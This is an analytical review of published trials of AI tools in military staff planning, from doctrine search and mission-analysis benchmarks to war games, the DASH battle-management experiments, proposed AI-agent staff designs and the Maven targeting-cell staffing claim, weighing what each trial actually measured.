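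## What have trials of AI in staff work measured?

Armed forces have tried AI on most steps of staff planning, from looking up doctrine to drafting orders and generating courses of action. Most of the published trials are small and American, and people who built or promoted the tools often ran the trials. Nearly all report how long the work took, but fewer compare the result with what people produce without AI.

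### Looking up doctrine

The US Army tested a commercial AI search system at Fort Leavenworth before LLMs were in general use. Stothart, Burland and colleagues (2020), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Systems Improve Information-Gathering Efficiency in Army Mission Command Processes?*, gave 90 questions about doctrine to eight retired officers and one Army civilian, who had served for 25 years on average. One question asked how commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) relate to decision points. Each person answered 30 questions with each of three methods:

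- ordinary search through a folder of PDF files
- the AI system as the company sold it
- a version adapted to the Army, which treated "MDMP" and "military decision making process" as the same term

Participants used the methods in different orders so that practice or tiredness would not favour any one method. Members of the team that wrote the questions marked the answers.

| Method | Answers marked | Correct | Share correct |
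|---|---|---|---|
| PDF search | 158 | 100 | 63% |
| AI system as sold | 152 | 109 | 72% |
| AI system adapted to the Army | 174 | 102 | 59% |

The AI systems brought no overall gain. Participants reached correct answers somewhat faster with PDF search than with the two AI systems taken together, mainly because the unadapted system was slow. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between PDF search and AI after allowing for differences between people, questions and answer times. The Army version was faster than the unadapted one but less accurate. Participants felt about equally confident and burdened with all three methods.

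The experiment could have missed a real benefit. The researchers lost 295 of the 810 answers to computer faults, and with nine participants they could reliably detect only a very large effect, about 1.4 standard deviations. The participants also knew the manuals well and had only three hours' training on the AI. The result is therefore evidence against a large, immediate benefit for experts, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit or a benefit for novices.

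The 2020 system indexed the manuals and showed people passages to read. Later tools that use an LLM can write an answer from passages found in a similar way, or draft a whole document. This saves reading, but someone who wants to check the answer has to go back to the passages.

*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) reports a test of this newer kind of tool on a Brazilian Air Force manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets. Four image analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test with the manual beside them. Three got every answer right and the fourth got eight. They took 26.5 minutes on average, and the fastest took 15.

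An LLM running on a computer with no internet connection also got eight right, in 7.1 minutes, when it gave only the letter of each answer. It took 20.3 minutes when it also had to give the justifications an analyst would need to check its answers. A smaller model was much faster but got only seven right without justifications and five with them. Both models are small enough to run on a laptop and are far weaker than the best current models. The larger one was slowed down because it did not fit in the graphics card's memory.

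The system matched only the lowest of the four human scores, though Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score. No analyst used the AI, so the trial can't show whether an analyst with the tool would beat one without it. The team has designed that comparison as its next step. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes another small Brazilian trial, in which three fighter pilots rated 15 AI answers on a five-point scale. Nobody tested whether the answers improved the pilots' tactics.

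### Mission analysis by 14 people and by two

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes the most direct comparison of a staff with and without AI. At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students carried out mission analysis in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two others built AI agents on Vantage, a Palantir platform, and used them to produce a parallel briefing. One agent read the order and doctrine and listed tasks, assumptions and risks. Another worked on intelligence, a third combined their output into problem and mission statements, and a fourth made the slides. The agents ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025 and has since followed with better models.

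The 14 students took about 5 hours, while the pair took 2 hours, half of which went on setting up the agents. The larger team therefore used about 70 person-hours, roughly 17 times the pair's 4. The article's breakdown of the larger team's time adds up to 5.5 hours, but that includes half an hour of rehearsal, and the article lists no rehearsal for the pair.

However, the article rates the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% when slides that relied on visuals are excluded. The intelligence section scored only 30%, because the agents could describe terrain and enemy positions but not draw them on a map. The AI briefing also lacked some risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions.

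Finishing the briefing could have used up much of the saving in labour and all of the saving in time. Suppose all 14 students had spent three hours checking the AI's text and drawing the maps. The total would have been 4 + 42 = 46 person-hours, still well below 70, but the commander would have waited 2 + 3 = 5 hours, as long as before.

The rating is also hard to interpret. A score of 100% meant an exact match with the students' product, so the scale measures resemblance to their work. If the students had overlooked a road the enemy could use, an AI briefing that included it would have lost marks. The article describes the AI's problem and mission statements as clearer than the students', but greater clarity could not raise the AI's score. The article doesn't report who did the rating or whether they knew which briefing came from the AI. Raters who know can be harsher or more lenient without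 meaning to.

The comparison had only one team on each side, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from the abilities of the people. It shows that two officers with suitable tools can turn a set of orders into a useful text draft in two hours, but it can't show how much time a typical staff would save or how often such a draft would be good enough to use.

### What AI leaves out of a mission analysis

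*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, measures the quality of AI mission analysis but not how long it takes. It tested 20 AI models on ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, such as an order, an intelligence summary and legal annexes, some of which contradicted each other. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail criteria for a good briefing, including mistakes it should avoid.

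Another AI model graded the briefings against these items. To check its grading, four qualified planners graded a sample of 190 items. Where a majority of the planners gave the same grade, the model's grade matched theirs 78% of the time. The planners agreed only moderately with one another on what counted as a pass.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Performance varied widely between parts of the analysis. These figures pool the models' results:

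| Part of mission analysis | Items passed |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the force must and must not do | 72% |
| The higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Forces and resources | 41% |
| Decision points and named areas of interest | 38% |
| Commander's critical information requirements | 31% |

The models performed best where the documents stated the answer and worst where the task required anticipating a commander's decisions. At the river, such a model might correctly list the reserve brigade, the crossing sites and the enemy's second echelon, but omit the commander's need to know when that echelon passes Phase Line Oak. Staffs already tend to write requirements that don't support any decision, and an AI draft could fail to fix that.

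About 60% of the failures were plain omissions, while under 2% were wrong or unsupported statements. This makes the drafts hard to check, because an officer can find nothing wrong in any sentence and still miss what was left out. A staff that writes its own short list of likely decisions before reading the draft can check the draft against that list.

The benchmark also penalises specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Briefings contained between three and five of these mistakes on average, depending on the model. A second score weights each item by importance. Suppose a briefing should make two critical points worth 9 each and one important point worth 5, for a total of 23. If it makes both critical points, misses the important one and contains a mistake with a penalty of 5, it scores (18 − 5)/23 = 0.57. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 0.574 across all ten crises.

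No human staff wrote a briefing for comparison, because writing one would take a team a week or more. A score of 62% could therefore be better or worse than a real staff's. The models had a 3,000-word limit, and some scored higher without it. Asking them to reason for longer made little consistent difference.

The college's 90% and the benchmark's 62% can both be right because they measure different things. The college compared an AI briefing with what 14 students wrote, while the benchmark compared AI briefings with everything experts thought a staff should find. If students and AI tend to miss the same things, an AI briefing can closely match the students' work and still be incomplete.

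### Three brigade orders at Fort Polk

A 101st Airborne brigade at Fort Polk used AI to write three orders for battalions to carry out in the field, which is harder than drafting a briefing in a classroom. Each order took about 23 hours, and the brigade sent out a warning order within an hour.

Three of its staff officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, found AI most useful for five jobs:

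- Reading the division's order and listing its tasks, limits and deadlines.
- Preparing a draft mission analysis, so that the operations officer began with a working document instead of a folder of notes.
- Turning speech into an order. The plans officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, with corrections from the intelligence and artillery officers, and the tool produced a first draft from the transcript 30 minutes later.
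- Updating timelines, task lists and other documents whenever the plan changed.
- Asking awkward questions. The brigade's executive officer had a tool generate some for a coordination meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

The officers regard the third job as the most important, because a commander's intent often gets lost when somebody else writes it up. But the talk and the draft together took only 50 minutes, less than 4% of the 23 hours. Nobody measured how long the same staff would have needed to write the draft by hand, so the time saved is unknown. The officers say they worked much faster than most brigades in such exercises, but they had no control group, and a well-trained staff might have been fast without AI.

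The brigade kept people in charge of developing courses of action. The plans officer worked out the concepts at a map with the commander and the operations officer, and did not ask the AI for any. This was a policy the officers chose and were satisfied with. They call it the most important finding of the rotation, but their account includes no AI-generated courses of action to compare with the staff's own. They also kept AI away from the commander's intent, the acceptance of risk, the authority to fire and the signing of orders.

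The tools reversed phase lines, invented control measures, miscalculated travel times and got some unit designations wrong. The officers warn that any one of these errors in a published order could cause units to fire on their own side or miss a meeting point. Section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat AI text as already checked.

Nobody published a count of these errors, how long the checking took, or how many errors a human draft would have contained. The listed errors are only the ones people caught, so the number they missed is also unknown. The tools ran under favourable conditions, on unclassified networks with a working connection. In combat, the brigade might lose the tools partway through an order.

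### War games and exercises at staff colleges

Staff colleges can run trials more cheaply than a brigade can. In November 2025, 32 students at the Command and General Staff College played a one-day war game in which an AI agent worked out the results of each move. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), an official Army article, reports that they completed nine turns of about 20 minutes each, whereas the college's dice-based games average about two turns a day. Students and instructors had built the agent in a little over a week, and the players received two hours of instruction in using AI.

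More turns let a staff test more of its plan. At the river, two turns might cover the enemy's approach and the reserve's crossing, while nine could also cover a destroyed bridge or an enemy move to the south road. The benefit depends on whether the AI's results are realistic. Hauck reports that the agent exposed blind spots in the students' plans, but does not say how many or compare the students with a group playing by hand.

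Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* examines realism more closely in another war game at the same college. The staff first gave its AI detailed instructions for every friendly action, but the results kept favouring the friendly side and people had to correct them. The staff then ran two agents in parallel and found that the one given only the main effort and key tasks produced more realistic results. Describing one side's plan in detail can apparently bias the outcome towards that side. This is a serious problem for a headquarters, which always knows far more about its own plan than about the enemy's.

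In one turn, the AI calculated that a friendly battalion of three companies would still have 75% of its strength after attacking more than five enemy companies, which would be down to 40%. The staff thought this too optimistic. The AI's explanation pointed to full support from aircraft and artillery, which the staff had assumed would have little effect. The staff then changed those inputs and ran the turn again:

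| Close air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The test showed that the results moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, which is a narrower finding than the article's conclusion that the AI's logic was sound. The results could all be 20 points too high and still show that pattern. Testing the numbers themselves would require comparing them with real battles or an established combat model. The exchange was still useful because it revealed an assumption the staff had not noticed it was making.

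A third experiment at the college used AI to play the corps headquarters above a division. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students acted as the division's staff. The corps cell had only one officer, from the medical service, who had little experience of targeting or intelligence collection but could use AI to send the students daily updates. When the scenario put a neighbouring division 12 hours behind schedule, the AI wrote two new priority intelligence requirements (PIRs) about a possible gap between the units. The article doesn't report whether either PIR served a decision.

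Intelligence and executive summaries seldom exceeded three pages in earlier years but averaged 20 with AI. The article presents this as greater depth, though it also warns that AI can produce "voluminous but shallow" products. Nobody measured whether the students understood more. By the third day, the AI was forecasting enemy movements five days ahead. But it was also helping to write the enemy's side of the exercise, so a correct forecast would be weak evidence that it could predict a real enemy.

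Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, wrote or co-wrote all three Small Wars Journal articles, so his experiments support each other less than three independent studies would.

The US Marine Corps's Command and Staff College studied whether students wanted to use AI. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a teacher and a graduate of the college, describes its 2024–25 planning exercises. A small number of students had access to an LLM in four of the five exercises. Surveys and the vendor's usage records showed that they used it most in the early steps, especially mission analysis. The few who kept using it said its answers got better. They may have been the students best at using it, so their experience doesn't show that others would have done as well.

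Students were keenest to use the LLM when working outside their own speciality. An artillery officer wanted its help much more when planning supplies than when planning artillery. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields, and they often found its answers redundant. Students also tended to ask each other before asking the LLM. These findings may help to explain why the experienced officers in the 2020 search trial gained so little. The college did not measure whether plans made with the LLM were better.

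### Generating and comparing plans

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army's research laboratory tested an AI planner in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, a leading LLM of the time, a mission to cross a river by four bridges and seize an objective. It wrote a plan in seconds, and software turned the plan into game commands. The researchers generated five plans with each version of their system and ran each plan ten times. A human expert played the same mission 15 times.

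Two rounds of human feedback improved the plans, and the best version's average score was 3.4% below the expert's. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest on average. The researchers think this may be because COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start, while the expert could redirect units throughout the game. The enemy was predictable, since most of its units defended fixed positions.

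Such losses may not show in the score. It adds 10 points for each friendly unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracts 10 for each friendly unit lost. An attack scores 100 if ten units cross, destroy ten enemy units and lose ten of their own, but it also scores 100 if ten cross, destroy five and lose five. A commander who had to fight again the next day would much prefer the second result.

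The laboratory has kept developing COA-GPT and took it to Project Convergence, the Army's largest experiment, in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) states the aim of cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds but gives no results. The laboratory also plans to study how AI changes the work of planning staffs.

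The US Air Force has published more figures, from three experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The experiments gave operators and AI tools problems to solve, such as matching weapons to targets or moving aircraft from a damaged base.

| Experiment | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | About seven times faster, with no more mistakes |
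| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute; 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

For DASH 2, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that choose a weapon for a target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools were about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the wider programme, is more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that some AI plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if people also made mistakes.

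Solutions produced this quickly are hard to check. Two of the companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were 70% valid. If the same were true of the companies' solutions, about 90 of the 300 would be flawed, and an officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours to check the solutions to a single problem. The commander needs only a few good options, so more options help only if software can rank them reliably.

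DASH 3 brought in American, Canadian and British operators and set harder problems, including protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human plans. This compares the best tool with typical human performance. The Air Force did not publish the results of the other tools or the best human crew, or the number of plans behind each percentage.

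Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, listed more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. They had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and often forgot or misremembered it. The AI tools received the same material, but the company that made the best tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the text into a form its software could use. That preparation may explain some of the AI tools' advantage, and a fairer test would have given the operators the cleaned-up data too.

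The caveats don't fully account for the tools' speed, and a tool that stores every missile's range has a real advantage over a tired officer. But generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can execute. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

The most dramatic claim comes from China, where researchers at Xi'an Technological University say a system using the Chinese LLM DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they say would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify this. The human figure looks doubtful because it allows only about 17 seconds per scenario. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) describes the work as generating scenarios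 for simulations. This is useful for training and testing, but it is a different task from advising a commander about one real battle.

### Connecting a whole division

The US Army's Ivy Sting exercises tested Next Generation Command and Control, its new command network, with the 4th Infantry Division. The published figures mostly show how much equipment the division connected. In the first exercise, in September 2025, an observer sent a digital fire mission to one gun. The second used three guns and a drone and tested four separate processes, up from one, according to the transcript in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). The division finished Ivy Sting 4 on 6 February 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4* (2026). Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reports that by then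 the division could fire from six networked artillery systems and had tested logistics and ways to overcome jamming.

In the second exercise, AI was used to recognise targets. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said his soldiers had spent the previous week training models to identify the old vehicles on the firing range as tanks. The models then did so, which triggered a fire mission. The test showed that the chain from drone to gun worked, but it couldn't show how well the models would recognise a moving tank, or a camouflaged one somewhere else, because the soldiers had trained them on the same vehicles.

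The series led up to Project Convergence, a trial in July 2026. AFCEA, a military communications association, published Ellis's count of about 8,900 participants. The Army says the network shortens the time from finding a target to striking it, but its announcement at the end of the trial gives no before-and-after times. It also doesn't report how long the staff took to answer a question or prepare an order. The exercises are good evidence that a division can run the network in harsh conditions against a live opponent, which is the main thing the Army needed to know before buying more.

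### Speed, products and decisions

A headquarters can improve in three ways, and improvement in one doesn't always bring improvement in the others. It can work faster. It can produce briefings, orders and plans that are more accurate, complete and workable. Its commander can also make better decisions, judged by the information available at the time.

At the river, AI might cut the time for analysis and briefing from two and a half hours to 15 minutes and get the vehicle count, fuel level and crossing sites right. The commander could still send the reserve against a column of decoys because nobody asked why the enemy had chosen such an exposed road. Another commander might receive a late, untidy briefing, suspect a trick and rightly wait. We can't judge these decisions by the speed or accuracy of the briefing, or by the outcome alone, since a poor decision sometimes succeeds by luck.

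| Trial | Speed | Quality of product | Quality of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine search, 2020 | Timed, with and without AI | Marked answers | Not measured |
| Brazilian image analysts | Timed, people against AI alone | Marked answers | Not measured |
| Army college mission analysis | Timed, one team each | Resemblance to the human briefing | Not measured |
| MA-Bench | Not measured | Expert checklist, no human baseline | Not measured |
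| Fort Polk | Timed, no control group | Errors described but not counted | Not measured |
| Army college one-day war game | Turns per day, against the usual average | Not measured | Not measured |
| Marine college exercises | Not measured | Students' own opinions | Not measured |
| COA-GPT | Seconds per plan | Game score and losses | Not measured |
| DASH | Timed against people | Share of viable plans (DASH 3) | Not measured |
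| Ivy Sting | No before-and-after times published | Not measured | Not measured |

The evidence on speed is the strongest. Several different tools produced drafts or options in much less time than people needed, and the differences in DASH are too large for small flaws in the experiments to explain. But these time savings apply to single tasks, and at Fort Polk a full order still took most of a day.

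The evidence on staff products is mixed, and the trials' measures differ too much to combine. AI did best when someone had prepared the data and the task had clear rules, as in DASH 3. It did worse with maps, and in MA-Bench it was weakest at working out what a commander would need to know.

None of these trials compared the choices commanders made in the same situation with and without AI. COA-GPT came closest, because the researchers played its plans through to a result, but they were testing the plans and not how a commander chose between them. The Air Force says it evaluated whether the DASH 2 tools helped operators make more effective decisions, but the figures it published cover how quickly options were produced, how many there were and whether they were valid.

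The officers at Fort Polk argue that faster drafting improves decisions indirectly, by giving the commander and staff more time to think. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by recording what staffs do with the hours they save. Staffs might use the time to question the plan, as the brigade's executive officer did, or to check the AI's drafts, or to write more documents.

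## Can a smaller or differently organised staff do the work?

If two students with AI agents can draft in two hours much of what took 14 classmates five hours, a headquarters might manage with fewer people or divide their work differently. None of the trials described so far compared a small headquarters with a full-sized one. The argument for change rests mainly on a study of three possible designs, done only on paper, and on one often quoted figure from the XVIII Airborne Corps.

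### The inherited staff and why it grew

*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 report by Jensen and Strohmeyer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the numbered staff sections to revolutionary France. Paul Thiébault's ideas shaped reforms there that led to Napoleon's general staff. Prussia made the general staff a permanent institution in the nineteenth century. The world wars then brought mass armies, very long fronts and operations that several services and allies had to run together. A large joint headquarters may now have nine sections, including one for training and one for budgets.

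Each staff section masters one part of the problem, and a common planning process combines their work. Jensen and Strohmeyer think the staff system grew because staffs kept responding to new complexity by splitting tasks into smaller ones, each with its own people. Each added section also increases the coordination needed, because six sections form 15 possible pairs and nine form 36.

Complaints about large staffs are old. Tactical Notebook's *Sherman on Staffs* reprints a passage from the 1870s in which the American general William Sherman associates a bulky staff with "slowness of action, and indecision". He recommends a small staff like the one Ulysses Grant kept through the Civil War.

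Jensen and Strohmeyer add a newer reason to shrink headquarters, which is that Chinese doctrine is to paralyse an opponent's command network with missiles, jamming and cyber attacks. A large staff in one place is easy to find and hard to replace. The two also say that a division's main command post can now work faster than the smaller posts that handle supply and protection, so plans are ready before the support they need. In *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (The Conversation, 2025), Jensen calls the habit of adding people to solve harder problems the "Napoleonic staff trap". In *Beyond Linear Planning* (2025), Liikola and Blomvall expect systems of many cooperating AI agents to disrupt traditional step-by-step planning.

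Some of the people making this case would profit from it. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's AI office paid for the CSIS study. A War on the Rocks article also calls for a new staff structure, and two of its three authors disclose that they are Scale AI executives with a commercial interest.

### Three designs for a staff with AI agents

Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three designs, each based on the work of a different sociologist. People make the final decisions in all three. The designs differ in where the staff officers sit, which determines who sees a question or an answer before it reaches its recipient.

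The Networked Staff keeps the functional sections but shrinks them and gives each one its own AI agent. Information passes mainly from agent to agent. In Jensen and Strohmeyer's example, a small intelligence team works with its agent on what the enemy might do. The result goes straight to the agent for artillery and missile strikes, which works out where targets may appear, checks munitions stocks and drafts a fire plan. Officers review the agents' conclusions before the commander gets them.

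Suppose the commander at the river asks this staff whether the reserve brigade could cross by 0400. The operations officers would ask their agent, which would get the fuel figure from the logistics agent. A logistics officer reviewing that figure could object that it was nine hours old. Such reviews catch errors but delay the answer. If a link between two agents fails, the rest of the plan goes ahead with a gap in it. Jensen and Strohmeyer also expect this staff to need alerts and revised information requirements to keep the traffic between agents from overwhelming the people who read it.

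The Relational Staff has the fewest people. Its agents work in clusters called netdoms. Each cluster contains no officers, covers all the main staff functions and completes a planning cycle within seconds. A "switcher", probably the commander, assigns the clusters tasks and chooses between the results. One cluster might plan to defend an area and wear the enemy down, while another plans an early strike to spoil the attack. At the river, the commander could have one cluster plan to commit the reserve at Phase Line Oak and another plan to hold it back and rely on artillery.

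In this design, the commander puts a question directly to the software, which returns a complete plan. No logistics officer is there to catch an outdated fuel figure before it gets into the plan, so the design depends on the commander knowing what to ask. Jensen and Strohmeyer also worry that an enemy would target the few trained switchers for assassination or blackmail, and that several switchers working together might lose time negotiating with each other.

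The Adaptive Staff follows the cycle of planning, carrying out and assessing an operation. It is smaller than the Networked Staff and larger than the Relational Staff. Its officers work with a planning agent that draws on doctrine, military history and lessons from earlier operations. Operations agents compare the draft plan with readiness, supplies and the enemy's likely routes, and send corrections back to the planning agent. The commander sees the revised options and can redirect the staff at any time.

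At the river, the operations agents might detect that the reserve was burning fuel faster than planned, and the planning agent might then propose refuelling it sooner. The commander would learn of the problem without having asked. But no plan in this design is ever final. Agents that wait for updates can delay a decision, so the staff needs a rule for when it knows enough to act. The brigade also needs the plan to stay unchanged long enough to rehearse it.

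| Design | Where the commander's question goes | Who checks the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | To a section, whose agent consults other agents | Officers in each section | Broken links between agents |
| Relational | Straight to competing clusters of agents | The switcher, probably the commander | A commander who asks the wrong questions |
| Adaptive | To a small staff and its planning agent | Officers who guide each process | Constant revision |

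### How Jensen and Strohmeyer tested the designs

No headquarters tried any of the designs. Jensen and Strohmeyer's team loaded more than 200 texts on doctrine, staff history and social theory into Donovan, a platform made by Scale AI, and gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The LLMs helped devise the designs, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and scored how each would perform against three kinds of Chinese campaign: a blockade, a wave of precision strikes and a landing. Groups of about ten officers discussed the results in three workshops in winter 2024.

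| Design | Blockade | Precision strikes | Landing | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.23 |

In Jensen and Strohmeyer's figures, the Relational Staff scored higher than the Adaptive Staff in the landing. This contradicts one of their key findings, that the Adaptive Staff scored highest in every scenario. They suggest that human judgement may matter more in a landing, which requires close coordination between many kinds of force. They give the Adaptive Staff an overall average of 4.39. Its three scenario scores average 4.23, which would still put it first overall.

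The statistically significant differences between the designs show only that the LLMs rated them consistently. Asking the same models the same question many times cannot show how a staff would perform under attack. The LLMs had also helped to write the designs they were rating. Jensen and Strohmeyer conclude that small staffs consistently produce more workable options, faster, than large traditional ones, but the published scores include no traditional staff.

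The study describes its results as illustrative. Its main recommendation is several years of war games that test different staff designs against the same threats, with annual reports to Congress. The study is useful as a description of the choices, but it gives no good reason to prefer one design over another, or over the present staff.

Jensen and Strohmeyer also make an argument that does not depend on the scores. They think a human switcher might show restraint that a faster process would not early in a blockade, when the rules are unclear and a mistake could start a war. They cite the Soviet submarine commanders who held back during the Cuban Missile Crisis. By the same reasoning, a headquarters might want one design in a crisis and another once fighting has begun, though changing from one to the other would carry risks.

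### Twenty people for two thousand

According to Probasco's 2024 study of how the Maven Smart System developed, the XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell. The corps's cell used Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises.

The comparison covers only targeting, which means finding possible targets, confirming what and where they are, ruling out unlawful ones, ranking them and assigning them to units that can fire. It does not cover supply, personnel, long-range planning or most other headquarters work. *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024), a web page from the study's publisher, CSET, narrows the claim further, to artillery.

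Probasco gives no source for the figure and does not define "performance". It could mean targets per day, minutes per target or the share of targets correctly identified. The study describes no test that measured both cells the same way. Its researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, attended a development exercise and received Maven data from the corps, a formal partner in the project. The figure is probably an estimate by people who knew the system well and believed in it.

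Even if the count is accurate, the two cells differed in more than their software. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, whereas Scarlet Dragon begins with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Satellites and digital communications also improved over the two decades between them, so Maven cannot account for the whole gap. The 20 also leave out some of the people the work depended on. At least 21 companies helped to build Maven, and Probasco's team saw several of their engineers teaching soldiers to use it during an exercise. A fairer test would have the same corps work through the same targets with and without the software.

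The claim has become firmer as people have repeated it. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people had accomplished work that required 2,000, and they cited only the 2024 study for this.

Army leaders hope to have a firing unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to reject a photograph of an empty field, but it seems short for judging whether civilians are in a building.

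If software let one person do the targeting work of 100, the headquarters as a whole would shrink by a much smaller proportion. A headquarters of 500 people, 100 of them working on targeting, would still need 401, about a fifth fewer than before.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect large savings in other work too, such as planning air strikes, but give no staff numbers. They also warn that fast software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people they need for sound judgement, and may leave a headquarters unable to cope when the software fails. They think speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the headquarters also changes who decides, who checks and who oversees. However, they say staffs will probably reject a new system that does not first fit their existing procedures. That favours introducing the software into the present structure and moving posts afterwards,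 once a headquarters knows where it still needs people.

### Wilcox and Metcalf's case against reorganising

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that LLMs are not yet good enough to justify reorganising staffs around them. They draw on experiments at the US Army War College in which LLMs were unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about real terrain, and at remembering more text than they can take in at once. An agent has to do such tasks one after another, so its mistakes build up. At the river, an agent might underestimate the crossing time, choose the wrong road as a result, and then forget that a crossing site had closed.

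The two games Wilcox and Metcalf describe took place in July 2025, and both used Donovan, the platform on which Jensen and Strohmeyer built their study. The version they specify ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The leading models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics and at long tasks with many steps. An agent can also use route-planning software to calculate travel times, and look up facts in a database like Maven's when it can no longer keep them in its own memory. Progress with terrain is harder to judge, since the brigade at Fort Polk was still catching reversed phase lines and wrong travel times in April 2026. Wilcox and Metcalf expect the technology to improve and limit this part of their argument to the near term. It is now a better reason to retest each task than to leave the staff unchanged.

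They also hold that generative AI cannot find the explanation for something unprecedented. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, which Wilcox co-wrote, attributes this to the models' training on existing knowledge. This is too strong as a general claim about novelty, because models have since produced original mathematical proofs. But unlike a mathematician with a proof, a commander may not be able to check a theory about the enemy's intentions until the battle is over.

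Wilcox and Metcalf's argument about ownership does not depend on any particular model. They say that good staff officers "own" a problem, meaning they treat it as if the outcome would affect them personally. The commander will act on their advice, and soldiers will live with the result. A person has to brief the plan and answer for it, which requires understanding it. If using AI starts to weaken that understanding, Wilcox and Metcalf want the staff to work by hand until it recovers.

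Jensen and Strohmeyer's designs differ in who is responsible for a claim, such as that the reserve has enough fuel. In the Networked Staff, a logistics officer is responsible for that claim and can argue about it with the operations officer. In the Relational Staff, the commander is responsible for almost every such claim but has the least time to look into it. The Adaptive Staff makes officers responsible for a process, such as planning or assessment, so a headquarters would need to decide which of them is responsible for the fuel claim.

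The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that staff structures must adapt to new technology and that headquarters must spread out to survive. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers who can audit the software's advice and take over when networks fail. The two sides still disagree about whether a few people who review a plan can understand it as well as a larger group that made it. Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves acknowledge that a staff using agents could lose the understanding it gains from the hard work of planning. The brigade at Fort Polk kept its ordinary staff sections and avoided this problem by having its officers devise each plan and using AI to write it up.

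### Reaching down and acting without asking

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and lets them decide how to achieve it. Commanders delegate in this way partly because they lack information. A corps commander who cannot see what a company is doing has little choice but to trust its captain. Live data shared across the force removes that limit, and can lead a headquarters either to control subordinates more closely or to delegate more.

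Senior commanders were already getting involved in low-level detail before AI. Jensen and Strohmeyer say that large staffs try to control both planning and execution, which leaves little room for mission command. Joint Staff J7 made a similar complaint about wake-up criteria. Wilcox and Metcalf think faster technology makes centralisation even more tempting. At the river, a division commander who can watch each tanker on a screen may start telling the reserve brigade which battalion to refuel first. These are reasons to expect more interference, but they don't show how often it happens in headquarters that use AI.

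The evidence that shared data frees subordinates is a little more concrete. Probasco reports that Maven gives Army staffs who coordinate artillery and air strikes direct access to satellite images, which they could not easily get without it. With a working shared system, Randolph House could have looked at the drone pictures of the trench himself in 1991.

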